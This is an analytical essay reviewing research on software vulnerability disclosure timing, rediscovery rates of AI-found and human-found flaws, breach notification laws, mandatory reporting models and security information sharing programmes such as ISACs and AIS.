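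The total volume of attacks did not change because attacks on those flaws also ended sooner. In a post for LSE Business Review, the two researchers suggest that immediate publication leads firms to install defences earlier, so attackers give up and move on. They therefore do not conclude that private reporting is better. This seems right for total volume, but a firm that needs a month to install anything is worse off when attacks come early.

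Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) found that immediate publication did more harm when many flaws were being reported at once. They think attackers may deliberately target these periods, when security staff are stretched. If the result still holds, releasing hundreds of AI-found flaws together would be worse than releasing them over several months, even with identical patches. No one has tested this on AI-found flaws, but the arithmetic about a maintainer's queue supports the same conclusion.

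The same alert data can be used to test the prediction of Kannan and Telang's model that paying finders leads to leaks. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) compared flaws from programmes that pay for reports with flaws that came by other routes. Those from paid programmes were just as likely to be attacked, but the attacks were later and fewer. Ransbotham's doctoral thesis, *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation* (2008), which includes an early version of the study, finds this benefit in the first week after disclosure. The 2012 journal version also reports a lower risk of exploitation, which probably means a lower risk on any given day.

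Any harm from leaks in these programmes therefore did not outweigh their benefits. But the buyers chose which flaws to pay for. If they preferred flaws that attackers cared less about or that were easier to defend against, that choice explains some of the apparent benefit.

More recent evidence is less favourable to publishing exploit code early. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020, with data from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average, and organisations took about 10 days longer to fix the flaw. Some of the gap may exist because people write exploit code first for the flaws that attackers prefer. Still, the slower fixes run counter to the usual argument that early release makes users patch faster.

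### From patch to first attack

The 16 days in the honeypot study are an early measurement of how long users have to install a fix before attackers start exploiting the flaw. Other figures are much shorter, partly because they measure something else. InternetNews' *Are Bug Disclosures Helping or Hurting?* reported an IBM finding that 80% of published flaws had an exploit within 24 hours. IBM counted flaws for which attack code existed, usually a sample, whether or not anyone had used it in an attack.

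Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Of the 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 that Mandiant tracked, attackers had used 97 before a patch existed. Honeypots give figures of the same order for single flaws. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes an attack on a 2022 flaw in a Fortinet network product within six days of someone publishing demonstration code.

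These averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. In the honeypot sample, 87% drew no attack, so not every fix is followed by an attack within five days. But when attackers do exploit a flaw, users who patch monthly will often patch too late, and nobody can reliably predict which flaws those will be.

Mandiant's figures also predate the AI tools now in use. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, notes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that language models make it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement. Bagnall argues that this is a reason to coordinate the release of fixes, even if keeping the flaw secret no longer achieves much, because every distributor that ships a fix late leaves its users exposed to low-skilled attackers.

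How much this matters depends on how the software reaches its users. Bagnall describes colleagues whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades to a cloud platform, but whose own workstations update curl automatically. Bagnall doubts that projects at these extremes need the same security process. A single interval between patch and publication for all software would be too long for the workstation and too short for the cloud platform.

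### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2017 two groups estimated how often a vulnerability found by one party is also found by another, and one estimate was several times the other. Both groups were addressing whether governments should keep vulnerabilities for intrusion or report them for repair.

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, studies about 200 working exploits that a private group had kept secret. After a year, about 5.7% of the underlying flaws had become public. On average, an exploit and its flaw lasted almost seven years before somebody else disclosed the flaw.

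In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined about 4,300 flaws in the bug trackers of well-known open-source software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and Android. They counted how often a second person reported the same flaw and concluded that this happened to 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. For Android, it happened to 20% within 90 days.

The studies disagree mainly because they counted different events. Ablon and Bogart measured how often a flaw that someone was keeping secret became public. Their data would not include cases where a second group found the same flaw and also kept it secret, so their figure is a minimum for rediscovery by anyone. Herr and colleagues measured how often two people who were both willing to report a flaw reported the same one. Their finders were often hunting for rewards in the same few products with similar tools,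 which makes duplicate reports more likely.

The flaws also differed. The private group had kept flaws that could be used to build working exploits, and it had reason to prefer ones that others would struggle to find. Bug trackers hold everything that reporters send in, including flaws that a common testing tool finds on its first run. Neither number is wrong, but there is no single rediscovery rate for flaws in general.

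In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2004) could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate over long periods, as if their work hardly reduced the supply. If the supply is large, two people searching at random will seldom find the same flaw, so frequent duplicates would suggest that something is guiding searchers to the same flaws.

### Duplicates in 2026

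In 2026 maintainers began to report that AI tools were producing this pattern. Clemens Lang had seen independent groups using language models report the same flaw within the embargo period, and took this to support treating AI-found flaws as already publicly known. In a reply in May, Bagnall estimated that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs had been reported more than once, while the invalid reports were each wrong in a different way.

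A rough calculation, using the earlier exposure formula with a 90-day window, shows how much difference the higher figure would make. The assumption is that attackers rediscover flaws at the same steady rate as the people in each dataset. Bagnall gave no time period, so the last row is calculated as if all second reports to Samba arrive within 90 days.

| Source | Share rediscovered | Days of exposure in a 90-day window |
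|---|---|---|
| RAND, secret exploits | 5.7% in a year | 0.6 |
| Herr and colleagues, all products | 15–20% in a year | 1.8–2.4 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 20% in 90 days | 9 |
| Samba, 2026 | a third, supposed within 90 days | 16 |

By the RAND figure, a finder loses almost nothing by allowing a vendor 90 days. By the Samba figure, about a sixth of that period is dangerous, whereas treating every AI-found flaw as public would mean counting all 90 days. However, the Samba figure is one developer's guess about one project, which is weak evidence, and Samba is a large, well-studied program that many people probably ran their tools on.

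A second source is Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI models. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,654 findings that Anthropic had marked as duplicates by 2 November (its table gives 1,670), up from two in September. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, takes the increase as proof that findings left waiting get found by others. But Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so the increase may mostly reflect when it recorded the duplicates.

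The duplicate rate also depends on which findings are counted. Duplicates were 4.4% of everything Anthropic's models had found, but most of those findings were still private, so no maintainer had had the chance to recognise them. In September, all of the ledger's duplicates were among the entries that Anthropic had made public. If that was still true in November, duplicates made up about 22% of public entries, much closer to Samba's one-third. The ledger's duplicate total also combines flaws that an outsider had reported first with flaws that the project already knew about and flaws that Anthropic's own models had found twice.

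In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, at a time when the ledger listed 202 as fixed. Evidently, someone had found these flaws, or removed them by chance during other work, while Anthropic's reports were awaiting human review. Garrity, who writes for VulnCheck and is openly sceptical of Anthropic's programme, expects more such cases as findings age.

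That expectation is reasonable, but it also means that some of the delay in AI disclosure now happens before the disclosure window opens. A 90-day clock that starts when the maintainer receives the report doesn't count the months a finding has already spent in the finder's queue. A finder that wants to limit rediscovery could gain more by shortening that queue than by shortening the deadline it gives maintainers. But if it shortened the queue by checking findings less carefully, it would shift that work to maintainers.

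### Defenders' duplicates and attackers' stocks

A finder choosing a disclosure window wants to know the chance that an attacker already knows about the flaw. Duplicate reports measure the chance that another defender knows about it, which can be higher or lower.

Defenders may find the same flaws as each other more often than they find the same flaws as attackers. People who point the same commercial model at the same popular project, with similar instructions, will tend to get the same results. An attacker who wants to break into a particular company may search an obscure product that no volunteer has looked at, and is unlikely to care about most of the flaws reported to Samba.

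But users are in danger if even one attacker succeeds, and there are many attackers. Suppose ten hostile groups each have an independent 5% chance of finding a given flaw. Any one group would share only 5% of its flaws with any other, but the chance that at least one of the ten holds the flaw is about 40%. Readers might mistake the RAND figure in particular for the risk from all groups together, because it describes what happened to one group's flaws.

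VulnCheck knows of attacks on two of the 442 flaws whose CVE entries it can attribute to Anthropic. That low number counts against the more alarming claims about AI-found flaws, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws were known to attackers before the fix. Attackers' discoveries become visible only when someone catches an attack, and an intruder who uses a flaw quietly against a few targets may never trigger an alert. Many of the entries are also only months old.

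The old honeypot study suggests a better method. It compared stored traffic with attack signatures that others wrote later, and found apparent attacks on flaws that had not yet been published, in one case 453 days before publication. Some of these matches may be false, since a signature can fit traffic aimed at a different flaw. Security firms that keep old traffic could do the same for AI-found flaws by searching their records after each fix for attempts to exploit the flaw before it was reported. This would miss careful intruders, but it would measure attackers, whereas all the 2026 figures on rediscovery measure the people who report flaws to maintainers.

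## Studies of breach notification laws

The largest body of research on legal duties to report security failures concerns breach notification laws. California passed the first in 2002, and every US state had one by 2018. Legislators hoped that people would protect themselves once they knew that thieves had their data, and that firms would spend more on security to avoid sending the notices. Advocates of a duty to report software flaws hope for much the same. Breach notices and flaw reports carry different risks, but if breach notification laws changed very little, these advocates need a stronger argument than the analogy between the two.

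### How researchers compare the states

California's law took effect in 2003. Eight states followed in 2005, 19 in 2006 and 17 over the next three years. This staggered adoption lets researchers compare the change in states that have just adopted a law with the change over the same months in states that have not. If identity theft falls by 8% in the first group and 3% in the second, researchers attribute the five-point difference to the law. They assume that, without the law, identity theft would have changed by the same percentage in both groups.

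That assumption could fail if states pass the laws because identity theft is rising, or pass other consumer protections at the same time. The laws also apply across state borders, because they depend on where the customer lives. An Oregon retailer that loses Californians' data must notify them under California's law. Firms in states without a law are therefore partly subject to one, so comparing states understates the laws' effect.

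Mihet et al. (2024), who use the state laws to study firms' financial decisions and innovation, also adjust for the "forbidden comparison". Standard regressions use states that adopted early as a comparison group for states that adopted late. Suppose a law cuts identity theft by a further two points each year it is in force, and one state adopts it at the start of 2005 and another at the start of 2008. During 2008 and 2009, identity theft falls by four points in both states, so the comparison shows no effect even though the law works in both.

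### Identity theft

The best-known estimate, from Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011), is that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, from all fifty states between 2002 and 2009, and adjusted for income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud, and laws that let people freeze their credit records. They found no sign that states with more identity theft had adopted the laws sooner. Chance played a large part in the timing. The Californian legislator who co-introduced the first bill attributed its passage partly to a spelling error and a page-three news story.

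In an earlier version with the full calculations, Romanosky and colleagues estimated the fall in identity theft at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The result is not very robust. When they measured identity theft as a rate per 100,000 people, the fall was about 4% and only marginally significant. The effect appeared a year after adoption but not at six or eighteen months, and stricter laws did no better than weak ones. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that people became more careful for a while and then stopped paying attention to the notification letters.

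The estimate also looks too large. The 5.7% reduction is measured against all reported identity theft, much of which starts with a lost wallet or stolen mail. In surveys cited in the paper, the share that started with a firm ranged from 12% to 35%, though most victims in the 12% survey were unsure of the cause. To cut the total by 5.7%, the laws would have had to prevent between a sixth and nearly half of the thefts that started with firms. But many people don't act on breach notices. Fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint took up free credit monitoring, and 44% of identity theft victims in an FTC survey had ignored breach letters. The true effect is probably nearer the bottom of the interval.

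Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, extended the study period to 2019. They also found less identity theft up to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period, and described their results as "precisely estimated nulls".

There are two reasons to be less confident in this null result than Vaaler and Greenwood are. First, every state had a law by 2018, so for the last years the regression could only compare adopters with each other, which is where the forbidden comparison causes the most bias. Second, the two studies give different dates for some laws. Romanosky and colleagues date Florida's and Texas's laws to 2005, Connecticut's to 2006 and Vermont's to 2007. Vaaler and Greenwood list Florida's under 2014, Texas's under 2009 and the other two under 2012, probably because later statutes replaced the originals. If their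 regressions used those dates, they counted years with a law as years without one, which would push the estimate towards zero.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) uses the synthetic control method, which is better suited to staggered adoption. The method compares each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft had previously followed a similar path. In the abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, Kesari criticises legal scholars for treating the laws as if they only informed consumers. Some laws also require notice to regulators or credit agencies, some allow private lawsuits, and the laws differ in how likely harm must be before a firm has to tell anyone. This matters for software too, because telling an authority and telling the public are separate duties with separate effects.

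### Counting breaches

Vaaler and Greenwood also tested whether the laws reduced breaches. Using records from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that collects reports of breaches, they found no fall in the number of breaches or in the number of records exposed. Romanosky and colleagues had decided against this test because the laws themselves cause breaches to be reported. If a law reduced the true number of breaches from 100 to 80 but raised the share that becomes public from 40% to 50%, researchers would count 40 breaches both before and after it.

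By contrast, *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* finds a significant reduction in breaches after the laws took effect, especially in firms that relied on sensitive customer data. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to repair weaknesses in their IT controls. Extra reporting would hide a fall in breaches, so this result is harder to explain away than the null result. However, reported breaches could also have fallen because firms learned not to disclose them.

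*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the effectiveness of these laws "far from settled", and the evidence from breach counts gives me no reason to disagree.

### Security spending

Looking at what firms did avoids the reporting problem. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, used the Internet Archive's copies of the websites of 213,810 US companies, which often record the version of the server software behind each site. To test California's law, Murciano-Goroff kept only local businesses such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes, since those outside California would have had few Californian customers.

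California's breach notification law led firms in the state that used the open-source web server Apache to run software about ten days (0.33 months) newer than they otherwise would have. This is 1.7% of the average software age of 19 months. The estimate rises to 2.7% if firms that hid their version are assumed to have had the latest one. The effect was larger for firms with more than 250 employees, whose software was about 7% newer. Firms using Microsoft's server showed no significant change, but the data for them show only major versions and would miss most security updates.

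Murciano-Goroff also found that firms with older server software were more likely to be hacked. If the age of the software caused the difference, a 1.7% improvement would lower a firm's odds of being hacked in a given year by only about 0.3%.

A much larger change came in July 2002, a year before the law took effect, when an unexpected announcement of a flaw in Apache led many firms to install the latest version. The average age of server software broke sharply from its trend, both inside and outside California. Murciano-Goroff left out the earlier months to avoid confusing the two effects. The paper doesn't set out to compare them, but news of a specific flaw with a fix available appears to have prompted far more updating than a general duty to disclose breaches.

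The details of a law may matter more than its existence. Murciano-Goroff cites earlier research by Miller and Tucker, which found that hospitals encrypted more patient data in states with notification laws. Many of these laws exempt firms from notifying people when the lost data was encrypted, so firms had a direct reason to encrypt.

### Bad news and share prices

A duty to report also gives managers a reason to control when bad news comes out. In *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024) used the staggered adoption of these laws to study stock price crashes. They found that the laws made crashes more likely, which they attribute to managers hoarding bad news to avoid an overreaction when they have to disclose a breach. The effect was stronger where managers had more to gain from hoarding or found it easier. Share prices are only indirect evidence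 of hoarding, because nobody observed what the managers knew.

Two other studies complicate this finding. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2024) finds evidence consistent with managers selling shares to protect themselves where regulators enforce the laws weakly. Those sales feed bad news into the price gradually, which makes a crash less likely. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* finds that shareholders' risk fell after the laws, as measured by the return they demand for holding a company's shares. The fall was smaller for firms that had already acted to manage cyber risk, which is consistent with the laws pushing other firms to catch up. All three results can be true, since a firm may improve its security and still hide its failures, but they make it hard to say whether the laws helped or hurt investors overall.

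Firms can also disclose on time and still avoid attention. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Jens Foerderer and Sebastian Schuetz examined US announcements between 2008 and 2018, using the *Wall Street Journal* to measure how busy each day's news was. They concluded that firms time their announcements for busy news days. According to *Firms time announcements of data breaches to bury the bad news* (2022), this timing reduces the median loss in market value from $347 million to $85 million. A software vendor that releases several hundred fixes on one day similarly draws less attention to each one, even if it doesn't intend to.

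### The 2023 rule for listed companies

In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, adopted a national rule requiring them to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The Atlantic Council's *Who's afraid of the SEC*, written while the rule was still a proposal, argued that it would be unusually useful because it combined public disclosure, broad coverage, standard reports to a single agency and a regulator with the resources to enforce it. Vaaler and Greenwood blame the failure of state laws on inconsistent standards and poor public information. The SEC rule is therefore closer to what they recommend, although it serves investors and not the people whose data was lost.

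The rule's effects are harder to measure than those of the state laws. It applied to most listed companies from December 2023 and to smaller ones from June 2024, leaving only six months when it covered one group but not the other. Companies in the two groups also differ in size, which affects how often attackers target them and how closely investors watch them.

The rule's four days start when a company decides that an incident is material, so the company has some control over the deadline. The rule also did not require technical detail about weaknesses in a company's systems if publishing it would interfere with the response. Although the rule was designed to inform the public, it therefore left out most of what a flaw report contains.

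### A model of reporting, audits and sanctions

Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, model a law that requires firms to report breaches to a government body, which then advises other firms. The steps below follow the fuller workshop version (Laube and Böhme, 2015).

Two identical firms each choose how much to spend on preventing breaches. An attack on one can spread to the other, so each firm's spending also protects the other firm. Neither takes this benefit into account, so both spend too little.

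In Laube and Böhme's model of two firms, each firm is assumed to miss one breach in five, based on a 1999 test of intrusion detection systems. A firm that notices a breach decides whether to report it. Reporting takes time and hurts the firm's reputation, while the benefit goes to the other firm, because the authority uses the report to help that firm stop attacks from spreading. Without inspections, a firm therefore never reports, no matter how large the fine for hiding a breach.

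So the regulator audits some of the firms that have reported nothing. In the model, an audit always uncovers a breach. The firm then pays a fine, S, as well as the cost it would have paid for reporting, R. If the chance of an audit is a, hiding a breach costs a(R + S) on average, and the firm will report when

a ≥ R / (R + S)

If the fine equals the cost of reporting, the regulator must audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so this would mean 40,000 audits. With a fine of nine times the reporting cost, 8,000 audits would be enough.

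A larger fine could ruin a small company that did nothing dishonest, because an audit can't distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. At the minimum audit rate, a firm that misses a breach pays R on average, whatever the size of the fine. But with a fine of 2R, half of these firms pay, and with a fine of 10R, a tenth of them do.

Whether the law lowers total losses depends mainly on how easily attacks spread. The table shows the model's results for values that Laube and Böhme chose for illustration. Reporting costs a fifth as much as the breach, the fine equals the cost of the breach, and the regulator audits one firm in six. Each figure is a firm's average cost, including spending on prevention, as a multiple of the direct cost of one breach.

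| Chance that a breach spreads | No law | Law, advice cuts spread by 16% | Law, advice cuts spread by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

When attacks rarely spread, the law costs slightly more than it saves, even with excellent advice. When attacks spread easily and there is no law, each firm expects a breach at another firm to reach it anyway, so it spends nothing on prevention. Audits make a breach more expensive, so firms spend on prevention again, and good advice makes that spending more effective.

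These totals count fines as a loss, although the state collects the money, and leave out the cost of running the audits and the harm to people whose data is stolen. Laube and Böhme conclude that a mandate makes most sense when attacks spread easily, reporting is cheap, firms detect most breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into useful advice. They consider the last condition optimistic and note that no evidence supports it.

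### Breaches that go unreported

Nobody knows how many breaches go unreported, since any count would have to include the ones that firms have hidden or missed. Public counts rose after the laws passed, which suggests that many earlier breaches had stayed private. Much of the underreporting probably happens because firms don't notice breaches. In one set of US notification letters, retailers and similar businesses had the lowest breach rate of any sector, but the highest share of breaches caused by hacking and the lowest share caused by accidental disclosure. These businesses probably failed to notice their own mistakes, since they are unlikely to be unusually careful with paperwork.

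Discovery dates are also hard to check. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* notes that regulators often rely on the discovery date a firm reports to judge whether it met the deadline, and tests whether firms misstate that date to gain time. A firm has a motive to do so, because early disclosure can reveal security weaknesses before the firm has finished its investigation and repairs.

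### Where flaws suit a reporting duty better

Some of the conditions in Laube and Böhme's model hold better for flaws than for breaches. A flaw in a library such as libxml2 exists in every product that includes it, so interdependence is about as high as it can be. The advice that follows a report can also be much better. An authority can tell other firms what kind of attack to expect after a breach, but a vendor or maintainer who receives a flaw report can produce a patch that removes the problem for everyone who installs it. AI tools also make flaws easier to find, which should reduce the share that vendors miss in their own products.

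Notices about software flaws can also be more useful to recipients than breach letters. Consumers get a breach letter after the theft and are told to watch for fraud, possibly for years. A notice of a patched flaw usually arrives before any harm, and the recipient only needs to install the patch, which a computer can often do automatically. The response to the Apache announcement in 2002 suggests that many firms will act on such notices.

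The advantage depends on a fix being available, because without one the notice may help attackers more than users. If people ignore breach letters when they get only a few a year, an IT department that receives hundreds of flaw notices a month will ignore some too, so it needs to be told which ones are urgent. The case for copying breach laws is therefore strongest for requiring vendors to tell customers about a serious flaw once a patch is ready.

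### Shame without customers

Breach laws rely partly on embarrassment, which has a modest effect on large companies. Romanosky and colleagues cite research that found a firm's share price fell 0.6% on the day it disclosed a privacy breach, and the fall did not last. Telang and Wattal found that software vendors' share prices fell by about the same amount when flaws in their products became public. The retailer TJX, parent of T.J. Maxx, reported costs of $178 million from a breach involving more than 47 million customer records, yet its quarterly profits were up 47% a year later. Embarrassment therefore affects commercial software vendors much as it affects breached companies, but the incentive is weak in both cases.

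It makes more sense to embarrass the companies that ship a library than its unpaid maintainer, who has no sales to lose and can quit, as Nick Wellnhofer partly did with libxml2.

Public totals can also mislead for the same reason that breach counts do. A project that invites AI scans and publishes every flaw will look worse than one that nobody has examined. Publishing flaw counts per project would therefore reward maintainers for refusing scans. Totals reported by finders, or figures for how quickly vendors fix the flaws reported to them, would do less harm.

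### Proving that somebody withheld a finding

A breach often leaves evidence outside the firm, such as stolen records for sale or fraudulent charges to customers, while a withheld vulnerability finding may leave none. Even if the flaw later becomes public or attackers use it, that does not prove a particular finder knew about it, because someone else may have found it independently.

This breaks the assumption in the model that audits always succeed. If an audit uncovers a withheld finding only with probability d, the condition for honest reporting becomes

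a ≥ R / (d(R + S))

If the fine equals the cost of reporting and audits catch one withheld finding in four, even auditing every finder would not deter withholding. To audit only one finder in ten, the regulator would need a fine 39 times the cost of reporting, compared with nine times if audits caught every withheld finding. A fine that large would frighten honest researchers who had misjudged a finding.

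Regulators might find it easier to detect undisclosed flaws at companies that use AI to search at scale. A human researcher can notice a flaw and never write it down, but a company that runs a model over thousands of projects has stored outputs and computing bills. An inspector could read these records or rerun the model on the same code. This would make d much higher for the few large finders, and the regulator could afford to audit all of them every year. Such audits would do little about individuals who use the same commercial models at home.

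Even with full records, the law would have to define when a finder knows about a flaw. If the reporting period starts when the model produces a finding, finders will have to report thousands of unchecked claims, many of them wrong or duplicates. If it starts when a person confirms the finding, a company can delay reporting by leaving findings unread. A backlog would not prove concealment, since many findings in Anthropic's ledger had to wait for human review with no suggestion of bad faith. Breach laws have a milder version of this problem in determining when a breach was discovered.

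### Whether a duty discourages looking

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, use a second model to separate spending on detection from spending on prevention. They find that requiring firms to report known breaches can lead them to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, rather than discouraging detection. One likely reason is that a firm can be fined after an audit for a breach it never noticed. Some enforcement practices may shift firms' priorities back towards prevention.

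No regulator is going to fine an outside researcher for failing to discover a flaw in someone else's software. If the reporting duty applies only to flaws that finders know about, it adds a burden for those who search and none for those who don't, so some finders will search less. How much less depends on how the burden of reporting compares with what they gain from a discovery. Large AI developers gain publicity and a test of their models, so a few hours of paperwork per finding will probably not stop them. A student or a small security firm might give up, or might keep looking and say nothing, while attackers would carry on as before.

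If a regulator held vendors responsible for obvious flaws in their products, whether or not they had looked for them, vendors would still have an incentive to look. A duty to report only known flaws would weaken that incentive, particularly for vendors who expect a scan to find hundreds of problems at once.

The hospital research suggests one way to reduce the harm. Hospitals encrypted more data where doing so spared them from sending notices, so they responded to the exemption and not just to the threat. A law on software flaws could similarly give legal protection, or a longer deadline, to finders and vendors who search systematically and report what they confirm. This evidence comes from one industry and a different kind of security measure, but it is stronger than the evidence that fines alone would make people report flaws that nobody else knows they have found.

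## Studies of security information sharing

Breach laws require firms to report breaches. Since 1998 the US government has also tried to persuade firms to share security information voluntarily, by offering legal protection rather than imposing fines. Voluntary sharing matters for AI findings because in April 2026 Anthropic gave about fifty large organisations a powerful bug-finding model, under terms that at first limited whom they could tell about the results.

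### What an ISAC does

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership organization through which firms in one sector exchange security information. A presidential directive of May 1998 encouraged the private owners of critical infrastructure to create ISACs and left the design to the private sector. Members would tell each other about breaches and how to prevent them, and the government would pass on its own warnings. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reports that nineteen technology companies announced an ISAC in January 2001 and that firms in finance, telecommunications, energy and chemicals formed others. Joining is voluntary, and members generally pay dues.

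Membership dues are probably a smaller burden on firms than writing up what happened and risking harm if the report gets out. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two cases from 2003 involving CERT/CC. In one, the security company NGSS cut ties after complaining that CERT/CC had passed its flaw reports to third parties, including potential competitors. In the other, a hacker intercepted CERT/CC documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems package and posted the details on a public mailing list.

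Membership figures are a poor measure of information sharing. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) judged from the little evidence available that sharing among members of Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) was minimal. InfraGard, a similar partnership led by the FBI, grew from 277 members in October 2000 to more than 6,700 by February 2003, but they saw no sign that its members had better incentives to share.

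### Why members hold back

Gordon and colleagues model two firms that belong to a sharing body. Each spends an amount x on security and passes on a share θ of what that spending produces. Firm 1 chooses x₁ to minimise its expected losses plus its spending:

P(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L + x₁

L is the loss from a breach. P is the probability of a breach, which falls as the firm spends more on security and as the other firm shares more information.

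One of the formulas they use for P is 1 / ((x₁ + 1)(θ₂x₂ + 1)). If a breach costs each firm 100, then without sharing, each firm would spend 9 and face a 10% chance of a breach, for a total expected cost of 19. If both firms pass on three quarters of what they learn, each spends 4, the chance of a breach falls to 5%, and the total expected cost falls to 9.

If firm A stops sharing while firm B continues, B receives nothing and goes back to spending 9. A then gets three quarters of that larger effort for free.

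| | Expected cost to A | Expected cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both share three quarters | 9 | 9 |
| Only B shares | 6.2 | 19 |
| Neither shares | 19 | 19 |

Gordon and colleagues prove that when two firms choose freely how much security information to share, the only equilibrium is for both to share nothing, because each does better by withholding. They assume no embarrassment, leaks or rivalry, which would make sharing even less attractive.

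Forcing members to share would not solve the whole problem, because each firm would still ignore the benefit its spending brings to the other. In the example, both firms would be better off if each spent about 5.3 instead of 4, which would lower each firm's total cost to 8.5. Sharing can even leave firms slightly less secure if they cut their own spending by more than the shared information makes up for, though their total costs still fall.

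Gordon and colleagues propose a subsidy that the members of an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) fund themselves. The ISAC charges each member for the losses that other members suffer, and pays it a fixed sum equal to the losses those members would be expected to suffer if every firm shared information and spent on security at the best levels. Each firm then has a reason to reduce the others' losses as well as its own, and the payments cancel out on average if all firms keep to those levels. But the ISAC would have to verify each member's losses and know how likely a breach should have been, which is far more than it could realistically find out. Gordon and colleagues also suggest subsidised insurance or regulation, and warn that a badly designed subsidy could encourage breaches.

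### When customers reward sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model that includes customer demand. Two competing firms choose how much security information to share and how much to invest in security, and then set prices. Sharing reassures customers, so demand grows for both firms. It also softens price competition, because a firm whose product becomes more attractive can charge more, which lets its rival raise its price too. One firm's sharing therefore encourages the other to share. The benefit is greatest for large firms and where products are close substitutes, so close competitors may have more reason to share than firms that barely compete.

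Even so, no firm in the model shares everything, because sharing more raises the risk of leaks. Firms that decide alone share less than would maximise their joint profits, and firms that coordinate still share less than would be best for society, since they ignore part of what customers gain. The paper argues for public incentives on these grounds, but warns that firms might use the meetings where they share information to fix prices.

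The two models differ mainly in whether customers notice that a firm shares information. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms also share nothing if sharing doesn't increase demand. Large companies that buy security products may well know which suppliers take part in an ISAC, but few people know whether their bank does or how much it contributes, so the more pessimistic model is probably closer to the truth for most sectors. Neither paper tests its model on data, and both call for studies of what ISAC members do.

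### Audits of Automated Indicator Sharing

The best public record of participation comes from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service run by the US agency CISA. AIS sends indicators, which are technical warning signs of an attack such as the address of a malicious website, directly between computers. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that an organisation joins by signing an agreement and connecting a server to its security equipment. Participants may contribute indicators, but most of them come from government agencies.

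The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has audited the programme several times. DHS OIG (2022) found that in 2019 and 2020 CISA met its basic legal requirements but made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. The next audit found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to The Record. The number of indicators fell by 93% over the same period, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. CISA blamed part of that drop on one federal partner that had stopped sharing.

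The 93% is therefore a poor guide to what private firms did. The fall in participants is more informative. Free riding doesn't explain it well, because a free rider stays connected and takes the information without contributing. Organisations that leave a free service have presumably decided that the information isn't worth the trouble of receiving, which fits the earlier complaint about quality. Participants could also leave a sharing body that passed on thousands of unchecked AI findings.

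These audits cover only one system, AIS, and firms may have shared more through ISACs or private contacts in the same years. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (September 2025) warned that CISA had no final plan for AIS once the law behind it expired.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, permits companies to share threat information with each other and with the government but does not require them to. Companies that follow its rules, which include removing personal information first, are protected from lawsuits over the sharing and from antitrust claims. Federal and state disclosure laws do not apply to what they share. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire*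 (2025) adds that sharing does not waive legal privilege, and that the Act limits the government's use of the information for regulatory enforcement.

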